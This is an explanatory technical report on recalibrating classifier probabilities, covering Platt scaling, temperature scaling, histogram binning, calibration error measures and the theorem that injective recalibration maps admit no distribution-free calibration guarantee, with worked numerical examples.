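# Platt scaling, histogram binning and scaling-binning: recalibrating neural network predictions, and why the calibration error of Platt scaling has no general bound

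## What is calibration, and how do the two basic methods correct a network's probabilities?

A classifier sorts inputs into classes, and most modern classifiers, including neural networks, also give each class a probability. A classifier is calibrated when these probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. For example, if a spam classifier is calibrated, about 80 percent of the emails to which it gives a 0.8 probability of being spam are spam. Many trained models are not calibrated. Recalibration, also known as post-hoc calibration, leaves the model unchanged and fits a small function that turns its scores into better probabilities. Two of the oldest methods are Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve, and histogram binning, which replaces a score with an observed frequency. Many later methods extend one or the other.

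Calibration is older than machine learning and comes from weather forecasting. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table from 1920 that groups 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40 and 49 percent, or 53 percent of them, so those forecasts were a little too low. This kind of check needs many forecasts, because one dry day after an 80 percent forecast does not make the forecast wrong.

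A correct ranking of cases is enough for some decisions, but where costs differ from case to case, the probabilities must be accurate too. *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers* (Zadrozny and Elkan, 2001) uses the records of a charity that spent 68 cents on each request to a past donor. A request is worth sending if the probability of a gift, times its expected size, exceeds 68 cents. The charity can't decide whom to ask just by ranking people by their probability of donating, because the threshold is 0.068 for someone whose gift would probably be ten dollars and 0.34 for someone whose gift would probably be two dollars.

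### Measuring the gap

Let $X$ be an input, $Y$ its label (1 if the event happens, 0 if not) and $f(X)$ the model's probability that $Y=1$. The quantity to compare with $f(X)$ is the true frequency of the event among all inputs that get the same output, $C = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X)]$. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, define the calibration error as the root-mean-square gap between the two:

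$$\mathrm{CE}(f) = \left(\mathbb{E}\left[(f(X) - C)^2\right]\right)^{1/2}$$

It lies between 0 and 1. The expected calibration error, or ECE, averages the same gap in absolute value:

$$\mathrm{ECE}(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,|f(X) - C|\,\right]$$

The ECE is never larger than the calibration error. Both are defined over the whole population, which we can't observe, so papers usually report an estimate under the name ECE. To compute it, researchers sort test predictions into bins, take the gap between the average prediction and the average label in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the examples. In this report, "true ECE" means the population quantity and "binned ECE" means the estimate, and the two can differ a great deal.

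The third quantity, the Brier score, is the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome, $\mathbb{E}[(f(X)-Y)^2]$, and lower is better. It splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(f(X)-Y)^2\right] = \mathrm{CE}(f)^2 + \mathbb{E}\left[C(1-C)\right]$$

This follows from writing $f(X)-Y$ as $(f(X)-C)+(C-Y)$ and squaring it. The cross term averages to zero because $C-Y$ averages to zero among inputs with the same output. This leaves the squared calibration error and the average of $(C-Y)^2$, which is called the refinement error. Among inputs with the same output, the average of $(C-Y)^2$ is the variance of a coin that lands heads with probability $C$. The refinement error is zero only when all inputs with the same output have the same outcome, and it is largest when the model's outputs give no information about the outcome.

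A two-class version of a toy dataset from Silva Filho and colleagues shows how the Brier score splits into squared calibration error and refinement error. A model outputs 0.9 for four cases, of which three are positive, and 0.6 for another six, of which one is positive. If these ten cases are the whole population, the true frequencies are 0.75 and 0.167, and the gaps are 0.15 and 0.433. The true ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.433 = 0.32. The squared calibration error is 0.122, so the calibration error is 0.35. The refinement error is 0.158, which added to 0.122 gives the Brier score of 0.28. A perfect recalibration would replace 0.9 with 0.75 and 0.6 with 0.167, removing the squared calibration error but leaving the refinement error unchanged.

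A model that outputs 0.4 for every case, because four of the ten are positive, has a calibration error of exactly zero. Its Brier score is 0.24, which is better than the original model's, but it doesn't distinguish any case from any other, and the refinement error rises from 0.158 to 0.24. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a set of images, half dogs and half cats, where a model that outputs 0.5 for every image is calibrated but of little use. A low calibration error therefore doesn't show that a model is good unless it is considered together with a measure such as the Brier score.

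Published Brier scores can mislead because conventions differ. With more than two classes, Silva Filho and colleagues sum the squared differences over all classes, which gives a score between 0 and 2. Their original three-class version of the ten cases has a Brier score of 0.71, made up of 0.19 for calibration and 0.52 for refinement. Other authors report half the sum.

### The recalibration setting

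Recalibration leaves a trained model unchanged and fits a map $g$ using $n$ fresh labelled examples, called the recalibration set. Each example supplies the model's score $z_i$ and the label $y_i$. After the fit, the system outputs $g(z)$ in place of the raw probability. The model must not have trained on these examples, because a network's scores look better on its training data than on new data. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, note that in practice the recalibration set can be the validation set, the data that developers hold back for choosing training settings. They also assume that training, validation and test data come from the same distribution. If the deployed system meets a different population, the fit does not guarantee that its probabilities will be calibrated.

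Because $g$ takes only the score as input, it cannot separate two cases with the same score, so recalibration never lowers the refinement error. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) points out that the refinement error stays the same if $g$ is injective, meaning that it never maps two different scores to the same output, and can rise if $g$ merges scores. So when the Brier score drops after recalibration, the squared calibration error has dropped by at least as much. A sigmoid with non-zero slope is injective and a histogram is not, and much of the later theory depends on this difference.

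All of this assumes two classes. A network that sorts images into a thousand classes outputs a thousand probabilities, and their calibration can be defined in more than one way. Top-label calibration uses only the probability of the class the model predicts. This makes the problem binary, with that probability as the score and a label of 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong. Per-class calibration is stricter and turns $K$ classes into $K$ binary problems, each with the probability of class $k$ as the score and a label recording whether the true class was $k$. Kumar and colleagues give a medical example where per-class calibration matters. A system assigns 50 percent to a benign tumour, 10 percent to an aggressive cancer and 40 percent to a long list of other conditions. The patient has good reason to care whether the 10 percent is accurate, although the cancer is not the top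 prediction.

Per-class calibration does not quite imply top-label calibration. Silva Filho and colleagues call these "classwise" and "confidence" calibration. They construct 40 cases in which each class's probabilities match their frequencies, but the 20 predictions with a top probability of 0.4 are right only 7 times, instead of the 8 that top-label calibration requires. A stronger condition than either is that the whole vector of probabilities matches the class frequencies among inputs that share that vector. This is very hard to check with many classes, since hardly any two inputs share a vector.

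### Platt scaling

Platt scaling was first developed for support vector machines. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary and outputs a signed score, which is not a probability, whose magnitude grows with the distance from that boundary. One could train a related model to produce probabilities directly, but Platt (1999), in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*, objected that this gives up sparseness, the property that predictions depend on only some of the training examples. He proposed training the machine as usual and then fitting a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, that maps its scores to probabilities.

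A neural network already has such a curve in its last step. For two classes it computes a number called the logit, $z$, which can be any real number, and turns it into a probability with the sigmoid $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Platt scaling puts a slope and an intercept in front:

$$g(z) = \sigma(az + b)$$

Suppose the logit is 2, so the network's own probability is $\sigma(2) = 0.88$. With slope $a = 0.5$ and intercept $b = -0.2$, the corrected logit is 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the corrected probability is $\sigma(0.8) = 0.69$. At a logit of −2, the same correction changes the probability from 0.12 to 0.23. A slope below 1 pulls probabilities towards the middle, which helps when a network is overconfident, meaning that its probabilities are more extreme than the observed frequencies. A slope above 1 pushes them towards 0 and 1. The intercept shifts all the probabilities up or down. In this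 example, it lowers the probability at a logit of 0 from 0.5 to 0.45. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, the probabilities don't change.

To find $a$ and $b$, one runs the frozen network on the recalibration set, collects the logits, and chooses the pair that minimises the log-loss

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\,t_i \log g(z_i) + (1-t_i)\log(1-g(z_i))\,\right]$$

where $t_i$ is the target for example $i$. The obvious targets are the labels themselves. Platt used slightly softened ones. With $N_+$ positive and $N_-$ negative examples, the target is $(N_+ + 1)/(N_+ + 2)$ for a positive and $1/(N_- + 2)$ for a negative. *Probability Calibration Trees*, a later work on recalibration, gives the reason: *Probability Calibration Trees* derives the softened values from Bayes' rule with a uniform prior over the labels. With 8 positives and 2 negatives the targets are 0.9 and 0.25. With 5,000 of each they are within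 0.0002 of 1 and 0, so the softening matters only for small sets. It does prevent one real accident there. If every positive happens to score above every negative, hard targets reward an ever steeper curve and the best slope is infinite, while softened targets keep it finite.

Platt scaling is easy to fit. In 2007, Lin, Lin and Weng proved in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines* that the fitting problem is convex, so a search cannot get stuck in a false minimum, and that the solution is unique unless all the scores are identical. They also found an error in Platt's published pseudocode and numerical problems in his algorithm. On one of their two datasets, his algorithm produced an average of 589 overflow errors per problem, while their replacement produced none.

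The gradient is zero at the minimum of the Platt scaling loss. This means that the differences $t_i - g(z_i)$ sum to zero, as do the differences multiplied by their scores $z_i$. The corrected probabilities therefore match the targets on average over the whole recalibration set, and the differences have no linear trend in the score. Two parameters can satisfy only these two conditions. Nothing in the fit makes the output at a score of, say, 1.3 equal the frequency of positives at that score, unless the true relation has the shape of the fitted curve.

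Some implementations of Platt scaling apply the sigmoid to the network's probability instead of its logit, which makes them a different method under the same name. A sigmoid of a probability cannot map every probability to itself, so this version alters the output of even a perfectly calibrated model. Silva Filho and colleagues test it on an artificial overconfident model and find that it does little to help, since its S-shape pushes probabilities away from the centre. Converting the probability back into a logit, $\log(p/(1-p))$, before fitting fixes the problem. Berta and colleagues evaluate the two versions separately. From here on, "Platt scaling" refers to the version on logits.

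For networks with many classes, the most popular variant of Platt scaling is temperature scaling. The network outputs a vector of logits, one per class, and the softmax function, the many-class counterpart of the sigmoid, turns them into probabilities that sum to one. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a single positive number $T$ before the softmax, choosing the $T$ that minimizes log-loss on the recalibration set. For example, logits of 3, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, but with $T = 2$ they give 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. The ranking of the classes by probability stays the same, so the predicted class and the accuracy do too. With two classes, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with $a = 1/T$ and no intercept.

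### Histogram binning

Zadrozny and Elkan started from the naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that treats the attributes of an example as independent within each class. Attributes tend to be correlated, so the model in effect counts the same evidence several times and its scores are too close to 0 and 1, though they still rank examples well. Their correction assumes nothing about the shape of the distortion. They sort the examples by score, divide them into ten bins of equal size, and record the fraction of positives in each bin. A new example's corrected probability is the fraction recorded for the bin that contains its score.

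Bins of this kind, with equal numbers of examples in each, are uniform-mass bins. The alternative is equal-width bins, which cut the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces of the same length. The choice changes the answers. Here are twelve recalibration examples in three bins, first one way and then the other, with each label in brackets after its score:

| Bin | Scores and labels | Positives | Output |
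|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-width, 0 to 0.33 | 0.08 (0), 0.15 (0), 0.30 (1) | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |
| Equal-width, 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.55 (0), 0.62 (1) | 1 of 2 | 0.50 |
| Equal-width, 0.67 to 1 | 0.71 (0), 0.83 (0), 0.88 (1), 0.91 (0), 0.94 (1), 0.97 (1), 0.99 (1) | 4 of 7 | 0.57 |
| Uniform-mass, lowest four | 0.08 (0), 0.15 (0), 0.30 (1), 0.55 (0) | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |
| Uniform-mass, middle four | 0.62 (1), 0.71 (0), 0.83 (0), 0.88 (1) | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
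| Uniform-mass, highest four | 0.91 (0), 0.94 (1), 0.97 (1), 0.99 (1) | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |

A new example with a score of 0.95 gets 0.57 from the equal-width bins and 0.75 from the uniform-mass bins. Neural network scores often cluster near 1, as they do here, so equal-width bins put most of the data in the last bin and leave only two or three labels in each of the others. Uniform-mass bins divide the labels evenly, so they are narrower where the scores are dense.

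Under either binning scheme, the map gives different scores the same output. With uniform-mass bins, 0.64 and 0.87 both become 0.50, which discards the information that distinguished them. This loss is the rise in refinement error that a non-injective map can cause. More bins would lose less information, but each output would be estimated from fewer labels and vary more from one recalibration set to the next. Zadrozny and Elkan kept to ten bins for this reason, accepting lower resolution for lower variance. They also advised using separate data for the binning step with most learning methods, though they reused the training set for naive Bayes. Scaling-binning, a later hybrid, first fits a curve and then averages the curve's values in each bin instead of the labels.

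With many classes, the usual extension of histogram binning makes one histogram per class and rescales the resulting numbers to sum to one. Guo and colleagues observe that this tends to change which class has the highest probability and reduce accuracy. Temperature scaling leaves the top class, and therefore the accuracy, unchanged.

Isotonic regression, another common method, fits a non-decreasing step function to the labels by least squares, so its bin edges are set by the data. Kumar and colleagues group it with the scaling methods. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) divide methods by whether they are injective, and isotonic regression is non-injective because its flat steps map different scores to the same output.

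### How far off are real networks?

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on binary tasks. In 2017, Guo and colleagues reported that this no longer held for deep networks. They first compared two networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. A five-layer network with a 1990s design had an average confidence close to its accuracy. A 110-layer residual network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

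*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* reports experiments that varied one factor at a time. Calibration got worse with more layers, wider layers, batch normalisation (a technique that steadies training) and less weight decay (a penalty on large weights). The paper does not claim to have proved causes, but it offers a plausible explanation. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower the training log-loss further only by raising its confidence. Late in one training run, the test error fell from 29 to 27 percent while the test log-loss got worse, so the network became more accurate as its probabilities got worse.

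On CIFAR-100, the 110-layer network had a binned ECE of 16.53 percent, measured with 15 bins. Temperature scaling cut it to 1.26 percent and histogram binning to 2.66 percent. Matrix scaling, a much more flexible relative of temperature scaling that applies a full linear transformation to the logits, overfitted the recalibration set and raised the ECE to 25.49 percent. Guo and colleagues wrote that temperature scaling outperformed all other methods on the vision tasks, which slightly overstates their results. It had a lower binned ECE than histogram binning in 12 of the 15 pairings of vision dataset and network, and a higher one in the other three. All these figures are binned estimates, which can miss error that remains after recalibration with a smooth curve.

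The 2017 result describes networks that are now old, so it doesn't show that every current model is equally overconfident. Berta and colleagues tested dozens of recalibration methods on nearly 2,000 dataset-model pairs and included the uncorrected model in the comparison. They gave each method a winrate, the share of other methods it beats on the Brier score. On the vision benchmarks, which mix older convolutional networks with recent vision transformers, the uncorrected model had a winrate below 0.2, so almost any reasonable correction improved on it. On two-class problems with tabular data and mostly classical models, its winrate was about 0.5, and no method improved on it consistently. For recent tabular models, including large pretrained ones, its winrate on two-class problems was below 0.5, while the three best methods exceeded 0.7. A winrate doesn't measure the size or direction of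 miscalibration, and the benchmark excludes language models.

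## In what sense is the calibration error of Platt scaling unbounded?

The calibration error of Platt scaling is unbounded only in the sense that no useful bound on it holds for every data distribution, however many labelled examples one collects. The error itself always lies between 0 and 1, as it does for any model. A model that always outputs 0.5 has a calibration error of at most 0.5, because no frequency is further than that from 0.5. A bound for Platt scaling is therefore useful only if it is well below 0.5, and ideally it would shrink towards zero as the recalibration set grows. A bound that held for every distribution, assuming only that the examples are independent and identically distributed, would be a distribution-free guarantee.

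Platt scaling has no general bound on its calibration error, partly because a sigmoid has a fixed shape that the true frequencies may not follow. An example with three scores shows this problem. A more flexible curve would not be enough to provide a bound, because no injective map has one. A theorem from 2020 covers this broader case.

### A three-score example

Suppose a network produces only three logits, −1, 0 and 1, each equally often. The event happens in 10 percent of cases with logit −1, 90 percent with logit 0 and 50 percent with logit 1. Suppose also that the recalibration data are unlimited, so there is no sampling error.

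With the true frequencies in place of the targets, the two conditions that hold at the minimum of the log-loss, known as the likelihood equations, become

$$g(-1) + g(0) + g(1) = 0.1 + 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.5$$

$$g(1) - g(-1) = 0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$$

An intercept of zero makes the sigmoid symmetric, so $g(0) = 0.5$ and $g(-1) + g(1) = 1$, which satisfies the first equation. The second equation then gives $g(-1) = 0.3$ and $g(1) = 0.7$, so the slope is $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. This is the only solution because the minimum is unique.

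| Predictions | Logit −1 | Logit 0 | Logit 1 | Calibration error | True ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected network | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.284 | 0.267 | 0.224 |
| Platt scaling | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.283 | 0.267 | 0.223 |
| Constant 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |
| True frequencies | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.143 |

Platt scaling's three outputs are off by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2, so its true ECE is 0.8/3 = 0.267 and its calibration error is the square root of 0.24/3, or 0.283. Platt scaling barely improves on the uncorrected network. With a finite recalibration set, the outputs would vary around 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and more data would only bring them closer to those wrong values. To reach 0.9 in the middle, the curve would have to rise and then fall, which a sigmoid cannot do.

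Always predicting 0.5 gives no calibration error but the worst Brier score of the four, because it discards the network's information. Predicting the true frequencies keeps that information and also gives no calibration error. Histogram binning with one bin per logit would approach the true frequencies as the data grew.

Platt scaling can also fail when the network never gives a higher score to cases in which the event is less common. Suppose the logits −3, −1, 1 and 3 are equally common, with true frequencies of 1/6, 1/6, 5/6 and 5/6. The network separates the cases into a low-risk and a high-risk group, but its scores also vary within each group, although the true frequency does not. The same two equations now give a slope of $\ln 2$, an intercept of zero and outputs of 1/9, 1/3, 2/3 and 8/9. The calibration error is smaller than in the three-score example, but it is still 0.124 with unlimited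 data.

### What a guarantee would have to promise

In both examples a more flexible map would work, since it could learn three or four frequencies separately. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, asked whether any injective map could come with a guarantee when the scores are continuous. A year earlier, Kumar and colleagues had raised a separate question, whether anyone can measure the remaining error. The next section discusses that question.

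Write $h(X)$ for the output after recalibration. A method is $(\varepsilon, \alpha)$-calibrated if

$$\Pr\left(\,\left|\mathbb{E}[Y \mid h(X)] - h(X)\right| \le \varepsilon\,\right) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

A model is $(\varepsilon, \alpha)$-calibrated if its output is within $\varepsilon$ of the true frequency, except with probability at most $\alpha$ over the draws of both the recalibration set and the new case. *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021) gives an example that relates this to the averages used so far. A model outputs 0.2 in 90 percent of cases, where the true frequency is 0.3, and 0.8 in the other 10 percent, where it is 0.6. Its true ECE is 0.11 and its calibration error is 0.114. Because the gap is at most 0.1 in 90 percent of cases, the model is (0.1, 0.1)-calibrated.

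A distribution-free guarantee requires the inequality to hold for every model and every distribution. Gupta and colleagues call a method distribution-free asymptotically calibrated if it has such a guarantee with some fixed $\alpha$ below 0.5 and an $\varepsilon$ that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. This requirement lets the method fail badly on a fixed share of cases. It is weaker than requiring the true ECE to shrink to zero at a known rate on every distribution, because if the ECE is on average at most $\varepsilon\alpha$, the gap exceeds $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $\alpha$. According to their Theorem 3, no injective method meets even the weaker requirement.

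### Why injective maps cannot meet it

The proof begins with what an injective map leaves unchanged. In the three-score example, an output of 0.7 tells us that the logit was 1, and nothing else. The frequency of the event given the output is therefore the frequency given the logit, 0.5. The same holds for every injective map:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid h(X)] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X)]$$

Platt scaling can change the estimate at each score, but not the frequency that the estimate should match. A map that merges scores replaces their frequencies with an average. If all three logits get the same output, that average is 0.5, which is easier to estimate than three separate frequencies.

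Theorem 1 then turns calibration into a confidence interval. If the method is $(\varepsilon, \alpha)$-calibrated, the interval from $h(X) - \varepsilon$ to $h(X) + \varepsilon$ contains the true frequency with probability at least $1 - \alpha$. For example, with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and an output of 0.70, the interval runs from 0.65 to 0.75. Conversely, the midpoints of valid intervals are calibrated predictions, with $\varepsilon$ equal to half the greatest width. So an injective method with a shrinking $\varepsilon$ would provide ever narrower intervals for the true frequency at each score, whatever the distribution.

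Theorem 2 rules this out when the scores are continuous, meaning that no single score has positive probability. If an interval contains the true frequency with probability $1 - \alpha$ on every distribution, then on any distribution with continuous scores it must also contain the label itself, 0 or 1, with probability $1 - \alpha$. The theorem extends a result from *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020), which builds on earlier work by Vovk and colleagues.

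Suppose each label is a fair coin toss, unrelated to the score, so the true frequency at every score is 0.5. After 1,000 examples, we might hope for an interval for that frequency such as 0.48 to 0.52. Now suppose we draw a billion cases from this source, record their labels, and treat them as an entire population. No two cases share a score, so the frequency at each score in this population is exactly 0 or 1. We then draw 1,000 recalibration examples and one new case from it at random, with replacement. The chance that any case appears twice is about 0.0005, and without a repeat the sample looks just like 1,001 draws from the original coin-toss source.

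A distribution-free method has to work on the finite population too, where an interval contains the true frequency only if it contains the label. We can almost never tell from the recalibration set which of the two sources it came from, so the method's intervals must contain the label nearly as often under the coin-toss source as on the finite population. We can make the difference as small as we like by using a larger population, which proves the theorem.

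### How large the error has to be

The floor on $\varepsilon$ follows from the coin-toss source. The interval must contain 0.5 with probability at least $1 - \alpha$, and it must contain the label with probability at least $1 - \alpha$. It therefore contains both with probability at least $1 - 2\alpha$. Since the label is always 0.5 away from 0.5, any interval containing both is at least 0.5 wide, and the average width is at least $0.5(1 - 2\alpha) = 0.5 - \alpha$. The calibration interval has width $2\varepsilon$, so

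$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{0.5 - \alpha}{2}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the floor is 0.2. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the recalibration set, so more data doesn't lower the floor.

This floor is enough to prove Theorem 3, but it can be raised. Barber's own bound for fair-coin labels requires an average width of at least 0.9 at $\alpha = 0.1$. For an interval of fixed width, the bound is higher still. If $\varepsilon$ is below 0.5, an interval of width $2\varepsilon$ cannot contain both 0 and 1, so it contains a fair-coin label at most half the time. Because $\alpha$ is below 0.5, the guarantee requires the interval to contain the label more than half the time. Therefore $\varepsilon$ must be at least 0.5, and a model that always outputs 0.5 achieves $\varepsilon = 0.5$ without any data.

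In the finite population, a coin-toss label is at distance $h$ from an output $h$ half the time and $1 - h$ the other half, so the average distance is 0.5 whatever $h$ is. Any injective map fitted on 1,000 of the billion cases therefore has a true ECE very close to 0.5. Gupta and Ramdas say that on some distributions every injective scaling procedure has "trivial ECE". Histogram binning avoids this because it merges scores. A bin with a hundred million of the cases has a true frequency of about 0.5, which a modest sample can estimate well.

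### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem also covers temperature scaling and beta calibration, a three-parameter relative of Platt scaling. Adding parameters doesn't make a guarantee possible as long as the map stays injective. Isotonic regression and histogram binning are outside the theorem because they can map different scores to the same value. A guarantee is therefore possible for them, but each needs its own proof.

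The theorem rules out a single guarantee that holds for all distributions. A flexible injective method can still converge to the true frequencies on each distribution, at a speed that depends on the distribution and that the user does not know. Platt scaling does not converge to the true frequencies in general, as the three-score example shows. This failure is separate from the one in the theorem, which does not apply to an example with only three scores.

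The theorem is still relevant to real networks, even though computers store numbers with limited precision and no network's scores are truly continuous. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) places the transition between discrete and continuous behavior at about $n^2$ distinct values, where $n$ is the size of the recalibration set. The width of a distribution-free interval can shrink when there are far fewer values than that, but it stays above a constant when there are far more. A 32-bit number can take about four billion values, whereas $n^2$ is 25 million for a recalibration set of 5,000. If a network's scores spread over most of the available values, they behave as continuous scores for a set of that size.

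Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, prove a finite-sample version that shows how a guarantee would restrict a method on ordinary data. Suppose a method guarantees a true ECE of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability $1 - \delta$ on every distribution. Then, on any distribution with continuous scores where the average variance of the label, given the input, exceeds $\varepsilon$, the method can return an injective map with probability at most $\delta$. For example, if every case has a true probability of 0.1 or 0.9, the variance is 0.09. A method that guarantees an ECE of 0.05 with 90 percent confidence can then return an injective map for at most one recalibration set in ten. This holds even if a sigmoid would fit the data perfectly, because a finite sample cannot establish that with certainty.

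The labels in the proof's finite population jump between 0 and 1 from each score to the next without any pattern, and few people would expect a typical network's scores to behave that way. But the theorem does imply that anyone who relies on Platt scaling also relies on an assumption about the data. Berta and colleagues describe parametric scaling methods as operating under specific distributional assumptions, and a later section sets out assumptions under which a bound does hold. The low binned ECEs that Guo and colleagues reported for temperature scaling are compatible with the theorem, which doesn't imply that any particular network is badly calibrated.

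### Nearly constant outputs

The theorem does not apply to a sigmoid with zero slope, which gives every case the same probability and so is not injective. Such a sigmoid is calibrated if that probability equals the overall frequency of the event. Gupta and colleagues exclude this case by requiring a non-zero slope. The exception hardly matters in practice, because a fitted slope is almost never exactly zero.

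A tiny change in the predictions can raise the true calibration error (ECE) from 0 to 0.5, as an example from Angelopoulos and colleagues shows. A score is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the event happens exactly when the score is between 0.25 and 0.75. The constant prediction 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. If the prediction instead rises slightly with the score, for example from 0.499 to 0.501, each output corresponds to exactly one score, so the true frequency given the output is 0 or 1 and the ECE is 0.5. With unlimited data, Platt scaling's best slope here is exactly zero, but any finite recalibration set gives it a small non-zero slope and an ECE close to 0.5. More data brings the outputs closer to 0.5 without reducing the error.

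An error that disappears when we round the outputs can still matter for decisions. The distance from calibration, a more forgiving measure, is the average distance between a model's outputs and the nearest perfectly calibrated predictions. It is close to zero for the nearly constant outputs. But Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, give an example in which tiny differences lead to bad decisions. A model outputs slightly less than 0.75 for the three quarters of cases in which the event always happens, and slightly more than 0.75 for the rest, in which it never happens. Someone who acts whenever the predicted probability is at least 0.75 gets every case wrong. The distance from calibration is nearly zero, while the true ECE is about 0.375.

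Platt scaling can also fail under the more lenient measure, distance from calibration. Rossellini and colleagues give an example with four equally common scores in which Platt scaling, applied to the raw probabilities, stays a positive distance from calibration even with unlimited data. The same happens in the three-score example, where Platt scaling is applied to logits. The outputs there are 0.2 apart, so a bound that Rossellini and colleagues prove for separated outputs implies a distance from calibration of at least 0.044. That distance is at most 0.133, the average distance from the Platt outputs to the constant 0.5.

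### Continuous maps that are not injective

The 2020 proof of Theorem 3 covers only injective maps, which give different scores different outputs. It doesn't cover a curve that rises and then falls, for example, because such a curve gives some pairs of scores the same output. Gupta and colleagues conjectured that a similar result holds for any parametric recalibration method whose output is continuous. A year later, Gupta and Ramdas described the theorem as showing that a method with a meaningful distribution-free guarantee can have at most countably many outputs, which is a broader claim than the 2020 proof establishes.

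Rossellini and colleagues have since proved most of what was missing. Their theorem applies to any procedure, injective or not, that guarantees a true ECE of at most $c$ with probability $1 - \delta$ on every distribution. If $c$ and $\delta$ are small and the labels are noisy, then with high probability nearly all outputs take at most $n^2$ distinct values. The proof again uses a large finite population. If only one case in the population has a given output, the true frequency for that output is 0 or 1, even if the map is not injective. This rules out an ECE guarantee that shrinks to zero for the rising and falling curve, because its outputs are spread over a continuous range.

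The theorem's constants are loose. It allows exceptions with probability up to $2e(c + \delta + 1/n)/\sigma^2$, where $e$ is about 2.718 and $\sigma^2$ measures the noise in the labels and is never above 0.25. For $c = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.1$ this bound exceeds 3, so the theorem is uninformative about a guarantee at that level. The bound can be below 1 only when $c$ and $\delta$ add up to less than about 0.046. The looseness doesn't matter for guarantees that tighten towards zero as $n$ grows.

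The theorem confirms the conjecture for guarantees on the ECE if "continuous" means that the outputs are spread over a continuous range. If the word only means that the map has no jumps, a constant map is an exception. The theorem also does not rule out a map made of long flat stretches joined by short, steep ramps. This map has no jumps, but nearly all of its outputs take only a few values, much as in histogram binning.

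## Can the remaining calibration error be measured?

The remaining calibration error can be measured if the model has a limited number of different outputs. Platt scaling's outputs vary continuously, so a test set can reveal miscalibration but cannot rule it out without an assumption about how the true frequency changes with the score.

The usual binned estimate of calibration error can be too low or too high. Within a bin, overly high predictions can cancel overly low ones, which hides some of the error. Each bin also holds a limited number of labels, so their average differs from the average prediction by chance, even for a perfectly calibrated model, and this inflates the estimate. Using more bins reduces this cancellation but leaves fewer labels in each bin, which makes the chance differences larger.

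### How binning hides error

To isolate the effect of cancellation, suppose the test set is unlimited. Take $B$ bins $I_1, \dots, I_B$, and let $f_B$ be the model that replaces each prediction of $f$ with the average prediction in its bin. The binned calibration error of $f$ is the calibration error of $f_B$. It is never larger than the true calibration error of $f$ (Kumar and colleagues, Proposition 3.3).

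The proof takes a few lines. Write $D = f(X) - C$ for the gap at a single prediction and $p_j$ for the probability of landing in bin $j$. The average label in a bin equals the average of $C$ there, so the gap for the whole bin is the average of $D$. By Jensen's inequality, the square of an average is at most the average of the squares. Therefore

$$\mathrm{CE}(f_B)^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{B} p_j \left(\mathbb{E}[D \mid I_j]\right)^2 \le \sum_{j=1}^{B} p_j\, \mathbb{E}[D^2 \mid I_j] = \mathrm{CE}(f)^2$$

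Jensen's inequality holds for every convex function, so the same proof with absolute values in place of squares covers the ECE. With squares, the difference between the two sides is the variance of $D$ within the bins, averaged over bins. If a model is too high by 0.05 throughout a bin, binning preserves the full error. If it is too high by 0.2 in half of the bin and too low by 0.2 in the other half, the errors cancel and the bin adds nothing to the measured calibration error.

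In the three-score example, Platt scaling gave outputs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, with gaps of +0.2, −0.4 and +0.2. In a single bin these gaps average to zero, so the binned calibration error is 0. If one bin holds 0.3 and 0.5 and another holds 0.7, the average gaps are −0.1 and +0.2, and the binned error is 0.141. The binned error reaches the true value of 0.283 only when each output has its own bin. Splitting a bin never lowers the binned error, by the same inequality. But going from 15 bins to 20 moves the edges rather than just splitting bins, so the binned error can fall.

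Binning can hide a large calibration error. Kumar and colleagues show in Example 3.2 that for any set of bins, and any model whose output covers the range from 0 to 1 continuously without repeating a value, there is a data distribution for which the binned calibration error is 0 and the true calibration error is at least 0.49.

The construction spreads the predictions evenly between 0.49 and 0.51. Suppose one bin contains the predictions from 0.49 to 0.50, which average 0.495. The label is 1 for the lowest 49.5 percent of these predictions and 0 for the rest, so the average label is also 0.495 and the bin looks perfectly calibrated. The next bin, from 0.50 to 0.51, also looks perfectly calibrated because the label is 1 for its lowest 50.5 percent and 0 for the rest. But the true frequency at each predicted value is either 0 or 1, so every prediction is off by at least 0.49.

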